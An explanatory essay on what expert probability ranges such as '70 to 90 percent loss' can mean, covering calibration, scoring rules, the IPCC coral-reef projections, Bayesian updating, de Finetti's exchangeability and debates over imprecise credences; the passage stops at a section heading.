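# Expert probability ranges and measured frequencies: what an estimate of "70 to 90 percent loss" can and cannot mean

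## Two meanings of probability, and the possible readings of "70 to 90 percent loss"

An expert probability range is a pair of numbers, such as 70 to 90 percent, that a specialist gives when asked about something uncertain. Governments, insurers and researchers often ask for such ranges on questions with few or no past cases to go on, such as whether a new reactor design will fail, how much of an ice sheet will melt, or how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The range may be computed from data or rest entirely on the expert's judgement, and readers cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

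A hypothetical marine biologist, asked about the future of a cod stock, answers "70 to 90 percent loss". Nobody could check this forecast as it stands, because it doesn't define "loss" or give a date. "Loss" might mean that the stock collapses, that the fishery closes, or that most of the fish disappear while a remnant survives. Forecasters call the period within which an event must happen to count the horizon, and it can greatly change the probability. An event with a steady 5 percent chance each year has about a 40 percent chance of happening within ten years and about a 79 percent chance within thirty.

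Conditions can change the number just as much. Perhaps the biologist means an 80 percent chance of collapse if trawling continues at its present rate. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it will, and the stock is safe otherwise, the overall chance of collapse is 20 percent. Even with all this specified, a reader still cannot tell what the range from 70 to 90 represents. A fuller version might read: "If the present catch continues, I put the chance that the stock falls below a tenth of its current size by 2050 somewhere between 70 and 90 percent, and my evidence does not let me be more exact." This is one of many possible versions, and others would mean something quite different.

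### Frequency and credence

A frequency is the share of a defined set of cases in which an event happened, or the share this would approach as the number of cases grew. Suppose a company runs 10,000 hard drives for a year and 150 of them fail, so the failure frequency is 1.5 percent. People who disagree about that figure can recount the failures in the logs.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 100 percent. An engineer who gives a 30 percent chance that the first crewed landing on Mars will happen before 2045 is reporting how strongly she believes it will. Her number is not a measured frequency, because a first landing can happen only once. A colleague with the same facts might say 10 percent. No count of past cases can settle their disagreement, but budgets, test flights and the history of earlier programmes can make one estimate much more reasonable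 than the other.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It says that frequentist probabilities come from observed samples. For example, a researcher who checks a random sample of an AI system's medical diagnoses can estimate how accurate the system is and how much that accuracy would vary in other samples. Such figures cannot express epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about how the world works that further learning could reduce. To express it, risk analysts often recommend subjective probabilities, which describe the assessor's own uncertainty given what the assessor knows. Wilson and colleagues add that anyone who gives a subjective probability should also describe the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is.

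People can use a measured frequency to form a belief about a single case. If a technician knows only that a drive is one of the company's 10,000, then 1.5 percent is a sensible credence that it will fail within the year. The 10,000 drives are the reference class, the set of comparable cases from which she takes the frequency. The 1.5 percent is the base rate, the frequency in that class before she considers anything specific to this drive. If the drive has started to click, her credence should be higher than the base rate.

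Drives in one company's racks make an easy reference class, but most questions have several possible classes with different base rates. Suppose a manager on the Great Barrier Reef wants to know what share of the shallow-water coral will die in the next severe bleaching episode. Bleaching happens when overheated corals lose the algae that live in their tissue and supply most of their energy, and it can kill them. The manager could use the worldwide episode of 1997 and 1998, which killed about 16 percent of reef-building corals, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The manager could also use the Great Barrier Reef's own recent past. Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019), writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, report that large reef systems such as this one lost as much as 50 percent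 of their shallow-water corals between 2016 and 2018. The worldwide class is broader and less affected by the accidents of one place, while the local class is closer in kind, location and time. Both choices are defensible, yet the local base rate is about three times as high. Applying a counted frequency to a new case therefore still requires judgement about which cases are comparable.

### How to grade a probability

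A single outcome can't show that an 80 percent forecast was wrong, because the forecast allowed for both outcomes. A set of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of claims that come true. If a forecaster gives 80 percent to each of fifty claims, she is well calibrated at that level if forty come true and overconfident if only twenty-five do.

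For ranges, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If an expert states a hundred ranges, each at 90 percent confidence, about ninety should contain the true value. Coverage of 50 percent would mean that the ranges are much too narrow. Both measures require many questions with known answers, which an unprecedented event does not provide. For such an event, one can look at how the same person, or people using the same method, did on other questions, but whether that record carries over is open to argument.

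Calibration alone is also a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, can separate her from a forecaster who actually tells wet days from dry ones. The most common is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For an 80 percent forecast of a loss:

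- if the loss happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who says 80 percent for events that happen 80 percent of the time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding those forecasts up to 100 percent would worsen the average to 0.20, because the one miss in five adds a full point. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does best to state the probability she believes.

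The formula takes a single probability. Applied to "70 to 90 percent", it gives a score between 0.01 and 0.09 if the loss happens and between 0.49 and 0.81 if it does not, depending on which point in the range the grader picks. The biologist has to name one probability before anyone can score her estimate, or say what kind of range she gave so that the grader can choose a test that fits it.

### What the two ends might be

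There are at least seven things that the biologist's range could be.

- It could be a credible interval, a range in which one person places a stated amount of belief. Such an interval has to be about some unknown quantity. She might think that, of all stocks fished this hard, somewhere between 70 and 90 percent eventually collapse, and be 90 percent sure of it. If she leaves out the "90 percent sure", nobody can tell a range that she would stake her career on from one that she would back at even odds.

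- It could be the spread of several people's single numbers. Ten biologists each gave one figure, the lowest was 70 and the highest 90. The range then measures disagreement, and possibly none of the ten would accept it as a statement of their own uncertainty. If an eleventh colleague joins and says 20, the range more than triples in width, although nobody has learned anything new about cod.

- Someone may have counted. If 48 of 60 comparable stocks collapsed, the frequency in the sample is 80 percent, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 90 percent. A confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The true value here is the collapse frequency among stocks of that kind. Whether this particular stock belongs with the sixty is a separate question, which the formula does not touch.

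- The biologist may hold an imprecise probability, a belief that she represents by a range because her evidence does not support any one number. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25 and 50 percent. They translate it into coin tosses: the evaluator considers the error at least as likely as two heads in a row and at most as likely as one head in one toss. On this reading no point inside the range has a better claim than any other, and the ends do not come with a 90 or 95 percent attached.

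- A computer model may have produced 70 percent with one set of assumptions and 90 percent with another, say with a low catch and a high one. Each end then carries its own "if". How likely the assumptions are is something that the two outputs cannot show, and a third assumption that nobody tried might have given 30.

- The biologist may only have said "likely", and an editor looked the word up in a table that assigns it the numbers 70 to 90. In that case the ends come from whoever wrote the table.

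- Finally, 70 to 90 percent may be the share lost and have nothing to do with chance: most of the fish will go and some will stay. An 80 percent chance of losing every fish and the certain loss of 80 percent of the fish have the same average outcome. A fishing town would not regard them as the same. In the first case there is one chance in five that the whole stock survives. In the second there is no such chance, but a breeding population is sure to remain.

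Only the confidence interval requires that somebody counted cases. The other readings may draw on counts, and a careful expert will usually use as many as she can find, but a reader cannot tell this from the form of the estimate. One sentence in a summary may also combine two or three kinds of uncertainty, because a committee can pool several people's credible intervals and a modeller can report a separate range for each assumption. The sources on coral reefs are open enough for a reader to separate these kinds of uncertainty.

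### A published case: coral reefs at 1.5°C

In the IPCC's special report on global warming of 1.5°C, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues write that even if warming is limited to 1.5°C, there will be a "further loss of 70–90% of reef-building corals compared to today". At 2°C or more, they put the loss at 99 percent. These figures are shares of coral lost, not probabilities that the reefs will die.

The statement is fairly complete for its kind. It gives a condition (warming held to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels) and a baseline (today), which is easy to overlook. The same passage puts the decline of coral reefs over the preceding thirty years at about 50 percent, so losing 70 to 90 percent of the remainder would leave only about 5 to 15 percent of what existed at the start of that period. But the statement gives no date for the loss, and the difference between 70 and 90 percent is not explained.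 The 70 to 90 percent also refers to slightly different things, first to reef-building corals and then, further down the page, to "today's coral reefs".

The IPCC cites five works for its range of 70 to 90 percent. One of them, *Differential climate impacts for policy-relevant limits to global warming* (Schleussner, Lissner and colleagues, 2016), gives the share of reefs at risk in a 1.5°C scenario as about 90 percent in 2050, declining to 70 percent by 2100. In this source, the two ends of the IPCC's range are figures for different years.

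To get these numbers, the researchers simulated sea temperatures at 2,160 mapped reef locations with 19 climate models. For each location, they worked out how warm the warmest months normally were between 1980 and 2000, since local corals are adapted to about that temperature. They then added up how far the simulated temperature rose above this level over a moving four-month window. They counted a total of 2°C, for instance half a degree too warm in each of four months, as enough for mass bleaching. Because reefs recover very little within five years of such an event, they counted a location as subject to long-term degradation once bleaching came more often than once in five years. Finally, they related the share of such locations to global temperature, which let them estimate the share for any warming path. In the 1.5°C path, warming has a probability of about 50 percent of staying below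 1.5°C throughout the century and about 70 percent of being below it at the century's end.

They ran this under three assumptions about the corals. In the constant case, the bleaching threshold never changes. In the saturation case, ocean acidification weakens the corals. In the adaptation case, the corals get used to heat, and the threshold rises steadily from 2°C in 2000 to 6°C in 2100. The results below, from Schleussner and colleagues, are median percentages of reef locations at risk. The brackets show the range that holds 66 percent of the projections.

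| Assumption about corals | 1.5°C, in 2050 | 1.5°C, in 2100 | 2°C, in 2050 | 2°C, in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold | 89 (48–99) | 69 (14–98) | 98 (86–100) | 99 (85–100) |
| Acidification | 94 (60–100) | 69 (14–98) | 100 (95–100) | 100 (91–100) |
| Adaptation | 9 (2–49) | 1 (0–2) | 39 (8–81) | 6 (1–50) |

The 89 and the 69, which the researchers round to 90 and 70 in their summary, are both central estimates. The uncertainty around each is far wider than the gap between them, at 48 to 99 percent for 2050 and 14 to 98 percent for 2100. Reading "70 to 90 percent" as an error range therefore makes the projection seem much more precise than the researchers claimed.

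The claim that the IPCC's range came from these two dates is an inference. The exact match at both ends supports it, as does the companion figure of 99 percent at 2°C, which equals the median for 2100. However, the IPCC chapter cites four other works alongside Schleussner and colleagues and does not credit either end of the range to any one of the five. One of the four, by Frieler and colleagues, is the source of the bleaching model that Schleussner and colleagues used, so the five estimates are not all independent. Schleussner and colleagues have also issued a corrigendum, and anyone who needs the exact values should check them against it.

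The decline from 2050 to 2100 suggests that the percentages measure reefs under heat stress rather than corals lost. In the 1.5°C scenario, warming eases off late in the century, bleaching becomes rarer, and some locations drop back below the limit of once in five years. A count of corals lost from today onward would fall only if corals grew back, which this method does not track. On its page about the method, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research warns that the exercise is not suitable for projecting the precise future of particular coral species, or their extinction. The method measures exposure to heat at the coarse resolution of global climate models.

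Later wordings dropped this qualification. The IPCC's October 2018 press release, which appears in the International Coral Reef Initiative's *Climate Change and Coral Reefs News*, says coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C. *Coral reefs face collapse as climate heats up, scientists warn*, a Daily Sabah article with reporting from the news agency AFP, says the same share of reefs is "expected to perish". Readers of either could not know that at least one of the underlying studies used bleaching more than once in five years as its criterion.

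None of this means the projection is too pessimistic. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues consider the underlying assumptions highly conservative, and point out that reefs tend to need more than fifteen years to recover from mass mortality, while the model allows five. They also list rapid adaptation to heat among the optimistic assumptions in such models, but that applies only to the adaptation case. The 89 and 69 percent come from runs without adaptation; with it, the shares at 1.5°C are 9 and 1 percent. Schleussner and colleagues call the adaptation case extremely optimistic and treat it as an absolute lower limit, arguing that corals build reefs too slowly to evolve so fast. That is a reasonable judgement about biology, and it changes the 2050 figure by 80 percentage points, more than the 51-point width of the range reported around the 89 percent.

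*Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* (Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues, 2025) compares the IPCC's 70 to 90 percent with two newer, finer-scale projections for the same 1.5°C of warming. In 2022, Kalmus and colleagues projected a loss of 95 to 98 percent, and Dixon and colleagues projected 99 percent. Both results are above 90 percent, but they do not show that the IPCC was overconfident, because 70 and 90 are medians for two dates, not error bounds.

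The 99 percent study also used a stricter test than the older model. According to The National (2022), it counted reefs as refuges if severe heat stress strikes them less than once in ten years, which is about the time a reef needs to grow back. In recent decades 84 percent of tropical reefs qualified. At 1.5°C only 0.2 percent would, and at 2°C none would. A reef that overheats every eight years passes the older model's five-year test but fails this one. The gap between 70 to 90 percent and 99 percent may therefore come partly from the stricter test and only partly from the sharper maps.

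A reef can also fail the ten-year heat test, and so stop counting as a refuge, long before it collapses. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2022) on the 99 percent study noted that not all corals bleach in a heatwave and that some species cope better than others, though it still predicted that the world would lose most of its reef biodiversity. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues call a reef "collapsed" only when it no longer has enough living coral to support its usual range of species, typically about 10 percent cover, and has failed to recover for more than a decade.

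## What the mathematics lets a range say

Published studies supported the IPCC's figures for corals, but the hypothetical biologist cites no sources for her estimate of "70 to 90 percent loss" of a cod stock. Arithmetic can still show what each reading of her range would commit her to. From here on, "loss" means that the stock collapses before an agreed date, and "survival" means that it does not.

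### One stock or five

Suppose the biologist believes that stocks fished this hard collapse at some fixed rate, and that every rate between 70 and 90 percent is equally likely. The chance she gives this one stock of collapsing is the average of those rates, 80 percent. If she thinks instead that the rate is either exactly 70 or exactly 90 percent, with each equally likely, the chance is still 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. A colleague who is certain that the rate is 80 percent also gives the stock an 80 percent chance of collapsing. For a single stock, all three beliefs would lead to the same bets and the same Brier score.

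The colleague's and the biologist's forecasts differ when the same unknown rate applies to several stocks. Suppose there are five stocks, which collapse independently of each other once the rate is fixed. The colleague puts the chance that all five collapse at 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The biologist who is torn between rates of 0.7 and 0.9 puts it at (0.7⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2 = (0.168 + 0.590) / 2 = 0.379. If belief is spread evenly over the range, the chance is (0.9⁶ − 0.7⁶) / (6 × 0.2) = 0.345. The chance that all five survive is also higher for the torn biologist, at 0.00122 compared with the colleague's 0.00032, nearly four times as high. A shared unknown rate makes the stocks more likely to all collapse or all survive, which matters a good deal to anyone who insures five fishing ports.

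The width also governs how much she learns from a result. Say the first stock survives. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her belief in each rate by the chance that rate gave to what happened, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to one:

- for 70 percent: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescales to 0.75;
- for 90 percent: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescales to 0.25.

Her estimate of the chance that the next stock will collapse is now 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.75, or 75 percent. If the first stock had collapsed, her estimate would have risen only from 80 to 81.25 percent. Her colleague's estimate stays at 80 percent either way, because he thinks he already knows the rate.

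| Belief about the collapse rate | One stock collapses | Five in a row collapse | Next one collapses, after one survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 80 percent | 80% | 32.8% | 80% |
| Evenly spread from 70 to 90 percent | 80% | 34.5% | 78.3% |
| Either 70 or 90 percent, equally likely | 80% | 37.9% | 75% |
| Some rate from 70 to 90 percent, with no weights | 70–90% | 16.8–59.0% | 70–90% |

The bottom row is an imprecise probability, so the biologist has to calculate every answer twice, once at each end of her range. Her range for five stocks is more than twice as wide as her range for one, and she has learned nothing from the surviving stock. Philosophers have argued over this last result, which is a difficulty for imprecise probabilities.

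### How many cases a range is worth

If the range is a 95 percent confidence interval, one can calculate the number of cases behind it. The usual formula puts the ends at 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the observed frequency p, where n is the number of cases. For an observed frequency of 80 percent and a margin of 10 points, n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.01 = 61.5. So the biologist needs about 61 stocks, or 62 to keep the margin within 10 points.

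Those stocks have to be independent, and fish stocks often aren't. If 60 stocks are spread over twelve seas, five to a sea, and the outcomes of any two stocks in the same sea have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 60 stocks then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval around 80 percent runs from about 62 to 98 percent. A reader can't detect this correlation from the raw count of 48 collapses out of 60.

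A credible interval doesn't require a data set, but we can estimate how much data would justify one. Statisticians often describe belief about a rate with a beta distribution, in which the weight on a rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and the average is a/(a + b). Each new loss adds one to a and each survival adds one to b, so a and b act as counts of losses and survivals. With a = 32 and b = 8, 89.7 percent of the belief falls between 70 and 90 percent, 6.6 percent falls below and 3.7 percent above. A biologist who calls 70 to 90 percent her 90 percent credible interval is therefore claiming to know about as much as she would have learned from 40 independent cases. If she started by spreading belief evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a and b would each start at 1, and she would need 38 cases. Most of the difference between 40 and 61 comes from using a 90 percent interval instead of a 95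 percent one.

The expert may mean something much weaker. If she would bet on her range only at even odds, a tally of between five and ten cases is enough to support it. Four losses in five cases give a 42 percent probability that the true loss rate lies within the range, and eight in ten give 58 percent. "Between 70 and 90 percent loss" can therefore reflect knowledge equivalent to anywhere from about six cases to sixty.

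When an event has no precedent, an expert who is 90 percent sure that such events happen at a rate of 70 to 90 percent should be able to explain what evidence is equivalent to having observed forty cases. Good theory or close analogues might provide it. If the expert has neither, the range is probably too narrow.

### What an outcome can test

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether the rate of loss is 70 or 90 percent. Collapse of the stock is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 times as likely at 90 percent as at 70, and survival is 0.3/0.1 = 3 times as likely at 70 percent as at 90. Survival is therefore stronger evidence than collapse, but the people who gave high estimates expect it to be rare.

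Suppose a sceptic wants odds of 20 to 1 before she will choose between collapse rates of 70 and 90 percent. Three survivals in a row would be enough to choose 70 percent, since each is three times as likely at that rate and 3³ = 27. Choosing 90 percent would take twelve collapses in a row, because each is only 9/7 times as likely at that rate. Real records are mixed, and she would need roughly 20 cases on average if the true rate were 70 percent and roughly 26 if it were 90. The collapse of a single stock therefore does very little to show whether an expert who said 70 percent or one who said 90 was closer to the true rate.

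It is easier to show that a forecaster's probabilities are far off. Suppose someone gives 80 percent to each of ten independent claims, and only five come true. If 80 percent was right each time, the chance of exactly five hits is 252 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ = 0.0264, and the chance of four or fewer is 0.0064. The chance of a record this poor or worse is therefore 0.033, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. A forecaster who had said "70 to 90 percent" could defend the same record by citing the low end of the range. At 70 percent, the chance of five or fewer hits is 0.150, which is too high to raise much suspicion, although at 90 percent it is only 0.0016.

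### The same range over a decade and a century

The date by which the loss must happen can matter more than the width of the range. If the yearly chance of loss is a constant h, a stock survives T years with probability (1 − h)ᵀ. A total chance P over T years therefore means h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For 70 to 90 percent, this gives:

- over a century, 1 − 0.3^(1/100) = 1.2 percent a year to 1 − 0.1^(1/100) = 2.3 percent a year;
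- over a decade, 1 − 0.3^(1/10) = 11 percent a year to 1 − 0.1^(1/10) = 21 percent a year.

A 70 to 90 percent chance of loss within a century puts as much risk into each decade as the same chance within a decade puts into each year. Two experts could both answer "70 to 90 percent" with different periods in mind and not notice that they disagree about the risk that matters for next year's quota.

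Percentages near the top of the scale also understate differences in yearly chance. A 90 percent risk over a century implies a yearly chance 1.9 times as high as a 70 percent risk does. A policy that halved the yearly chance would reduce a 90 percent century risk only to 68 percent.

A constant yearly chance of collapse is a simplifying assumption. Most of the risk to a stock may fall in the first few years, or the risk may grow as the water warms. If the yearly chance is constant, an estimate with a fixed deadline should fall with each year that passes without a collapse. An expert who gives an 80 percent chance of collapse within a century, and sees thirty years pass without one, should put the risk over the remaining seventy years at 1 − 0.2^0.7, or about 68 percent, even though her estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

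### De Finetti's link between belief and frequency

These calculations treat "the collapse rate" as a real quantity that the biologist has opinions about. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probability is only degree of belief, showed that she needs only opinions about stocks, which people can observe, and doesn't have to assume that such a rate exists.

His key idea is exchangeability. A person's beliefs about a series of yes-or-no events are exchangeable if the probability she gives to any pattern depends only on how many times the event happens in it, and not on the order. The beliefs of the biologist who gives equal weight to 70 and 90 percent are exchangeable. She gives "collapse, collapse, survive", "collapse, survive, collapse" and "survive, collapse, collapse" the same probability, (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.114.

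De Finetti proved the converse, that exchangeable beliefs over infinite sequences of such events can be represented as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments (Poirier 2010, *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*). Anyone who thinks the order doesn't matter, however long the series runs, must bet as if there were a fixed unknown rate and she had spread her belief over its possible values, which are the values the long-run frequency might take. Her credible interval for "the rate" then summarizes how she would bet on long runs of stocks, and she need not suppose that the rate exists outside her own beliefs.

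In a 1974 preface quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, de Finetti writes that the theorem "acts as a bridge connecting this new approach with the old". The old approach was the frequency view. To count trials together, a frequentist must treat them as equally probable and independent, but de Finetti held that equal probability and independence are virtually impossible to define for individual events in terms of frequency. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, argues that subjectivism became a full-fledged interpretation of probability only once exchangeability had tied belief to frequency. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, the psychologist who wrote the Bayesian Spectacles post, admits, though, that the equation seems to him to state the obvious.

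The theorem requires a series that could go on forever. Suppose a biologist is sure that exactly one of two neighbouring stocks will collapse, but has no idea which. Her probabilities don't depend on the order of the stocks, yet no mixture of rates fits them. A mixture that gives two collapses a probability of zero must put all its weight on a collapse rate of zero, which would make a single collapse impossible too.

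The mathematics also leaves the hardest judgement to the biologist, who must decide whether cod off Newfoundland and cod in the North Sea are exchangeable. If she thinks that warm-water stocks disappear first, they aren't. Her bets can be consistent with one another even if she is badly wrong about the fish. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* reports that de Finetti's critics commonly find his view too permissive, because it allows degrees of belief that most people would consider imprudent.

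A first-of-its-kind event poses a more serious problem because it may not belong to any series. The expert can imagine one, such as a thousand worlds in the same position as ours, and spread her belief over the possible shares of them that end in loss. But nobody can observe those worlds, so the only part of her opinion that bets or outcomes can test is the average, 80 percent. To show how firm that average is, she can grade the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak, as Wilson and colleagues suggest. A careful assessment based on little data would still be graded weak.

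### The reference class returns

The manager on the Great Barrier Reef had to choose between two reference classes. The biologist also has two, and she can't avoid the choice by combining their frequencies. Suppose 48 of 60 heavily fished stocks collapsed (80 percent), and 12 of 40 cold-water stocks did (30 percent). Her stock is heavily fished and lives in cold water, and the two frequencies don't determine the rate for stocks that are both. She could count only those stocks, but there may be very few. If there are three and two collapsed, an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 to 99 percent, so the class that fits her stock best provides almost no information.

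Many philosophers have thought this problem fatal to defining probability as frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations. (The propensity view takes probability to be a physical tendency, like a coin's tendency to land heads.) The cod example shows how it affects subjectivism. If rational belief only has to be consistent, the biologist may answer 30, 80 or any other number. If it also has to respect known frequencies, she needs a way to choose which frequency to use, just as the frequentist does.

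Medicine has the same dispute. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors interpret a probability as a credence about the individual patient, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this interpretation does not solve the underlying problem. That seems right, because a doctor who treats the number as a credence must still decide whether to take the patient's age, genes or hospital into account.

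*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for any individual case. This helps an insurer with ten thousand policies, but not an expert judging a single unprecedented event. A good part of the spread between experts on such events may come from choosing different comparisons.

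### Should a belief ever be a range?

So far the biologist has had exact beliefs about an unknown rate, except in the bottom row of the table. Some philosophers think that row describes the right attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of estimating the probability that global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why the answer isn't 0.75001. John Maynard Keynes had already denied in 1921 that every argument's probability can have a numerical value, according to the encyclopedia's *Historical appendix*.

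The usual model represents a believer's state of mind with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give to a claim are the ends of the range. When evidence comes in, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

Defenders of ranges mostly base their case on the limits of the evidence rather than on human weakness. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) sets out their views before arguing against them. James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Isaac Levi thinks that a calm and clear-headed person can find any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary". Peter Walley considers lack of information the most important source of imprecision. On this view, a biologist who could think faster but had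 the same evidence should still give a range.

Levi distinguishes a credence that is a range from an exact credence that the biologist can't identify by introspection, though she might report the same range in both cases. A choice between payments can distinguish them. Suppose she is offered either a ticket worth $100 if the stock collapses or $80 in cash, and she can't choose. If her credence is exactly 80 percent, she is indifferent, and she should take the cash once it is raised to $81. If her credence is a range, the ticket is worth somewhere between $70 and $90 to her, so she is still undecided at $81.

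Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn is the best-known evidence that people hold beliefs of this kind. It contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". No exact probabilities fit both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than blue, but the second requires blue plus yellow to be more probable than red plus yellow, and therefore blue to be more probable than red. A range for blue from zero to two thirds can accommodate both preferences if the person dislikes unknown odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that some experiments found the pattern to be rarer than people suppose, and that it may only reflect a sensible suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

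Lyon (2017) discusses the learning difficulty in the table as the inductive learning problem. If every committee member is certain of some fixed loss rate, no evidence changes any member's estimate, and the range stays at 70 to 90 percent. The solution is to appoint members who can learn. Suppose the most optimistic member starts with a tally of 28 losses in 40 cases and the most pessimistic with 36 in 40. After 60 new stocks, 48 of which collapse, their tallies are 76 and 84 losses in 100, and the range has narrowed from 20 points to 8. This works, but the amount of narrowing depends on the size of the starting tally, which somebody had to choose. If the members had started with the same loss rates in 400 cases, the range would have narrowed only to about 17 points.

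### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks the whole approach fails at the point of action. He imagines an agent who cares only about money and whose belief that it will rain runs from 10 to 80 percent. She is offered two bets in quick succession, and knows beforehand that both are coming. The argument works for any range if one adjusts the stakes, so here it is for the biologist at 70 to 90 percent:

- Bet A: she loses $20 if the stock collapses and wins $85 if it survives.
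- Bet B: she wins $25 if the stock collapses and loses $80 if it survives.

Taking both bets earns her $5 whatever happens, and refusing both earns nothing, so refusing both is a mistake. Bet A has an expected value of 85 − 105p dollars, where p is the chance of collapse, and is worth taking if p is below 81 percent. Bet B has an expected value of 105p − 80 dollars and is worth taking if p is above 76 percent. Somebody with an exact credence never refuses both, because every value of p makes at least one of the bets worth taking.

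For the biologist with a range, Bet A is worth anything from +$11.50 to −$9.50, and Bet B anything from −$6.50 to +$14.50. Each bet looks optional by itself, so it seems she may refuse both and give up a certain $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact credences. He doesn't claim that everyone with the same evidence must have the same credence, so ten biologists could have different credences between 70 and 90 percent and all be rational.

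Elga then considers rules that might keep her from refusing both bets. She could bet at the midpoint of her range, 80 percent. But if her evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price of $80 for a $100 ticket. She could narrow her range to fit whatever she has just done, so that refusing A makes her more confident of a collapse. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make a person more confident of rain, with no new evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that when B arrives, its payoffs are the same as if nobody had ever offered A, and she cares only about money, so having refused A should not constrain her choice. He makes the same objection to a rule that forbids refusing both bets but allows refusing either one.

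Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be rational. Elga finds this implausible and says he has no further argument. Much of the dispute depends on that intuition.

Elga has since corrected part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), where he grants that one existing rule escapes it. Under that rule, the agent judges each option by the least favourable number in her range and anticipates her own later choices. The biologist sees that if she takes A, she will then take B, because both together guarantee her $5 while A alone could be worth −$9.50. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too, since its worst value is −$6.50. So she takes A and then B.

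However, the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose her range for collapse is 30 to 70 percent. Somebody tosses a fair coin out of her sight and offers her a bet. She wins $12 if the coin shows heads and the stock collapses, or if it shows tails and the stock survives. Otherwise she loses $10. Every member of her committee gives this bet a 50 percent chance, so it is worth $1. But if she sees the coin first, she faces a plain bet on collapse or on survival, and her lowest probability of winning is 30 percent either way. At that probability the expected loss is $3.40, so she refuses. Since she can foresee this, under the rule she should pay up to $1 to keep the coin covered.

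Other philosophers dispute Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can choose reasonably. Chandler holds in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established everything his argument needs. Roberts (2013) treats imprecise credence as a case of vagueness in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*. This view has some appeal for a range like the biologist's, because anyone who finds 80 percent too exact should find endpoints of exactly 70 and 90 percent too exact as well.

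In July 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, shared Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. The poster agreed with Elga, and so wasn't concerned by some writers' argument that we know too little about the distant effects of our actions to have any impartial reason to prefer one action over another. That argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

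After the correction, the two bets no longer rule out imprecise credences. They do show that people need a decision rule before they can act on a range, and that the rule can matter as much as the numbers. Suppose that a collapse would cost a port $100 million and that closing the fishery would certainly prevent it. If closure costs $50 million, it is worthwhile at any chance of collapse above 50 percent, and so across the whole range from 70 to 90 percent. If closure costs $85 million, an official who reads the range as 80 percent keeps the fishery open, because the expected loss from a collapse is $80 million. An official who plans for the worst case in the range, 90 percent, expects a loss of $90 million and closes the fishery.

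## Tests of stated ranges against known answers

Both officials in the fishery example trusted the ends of the biologist's range, but the outcome for one cod stock can't show whether her ranges are reliable. Psychologists can, however, ask people for ranges on many quantities with known values, such as city populations, and count how often the ranges contain the true value. They usually contain it far less often than people's stated confidence implies.

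### Coverage in the laboratory

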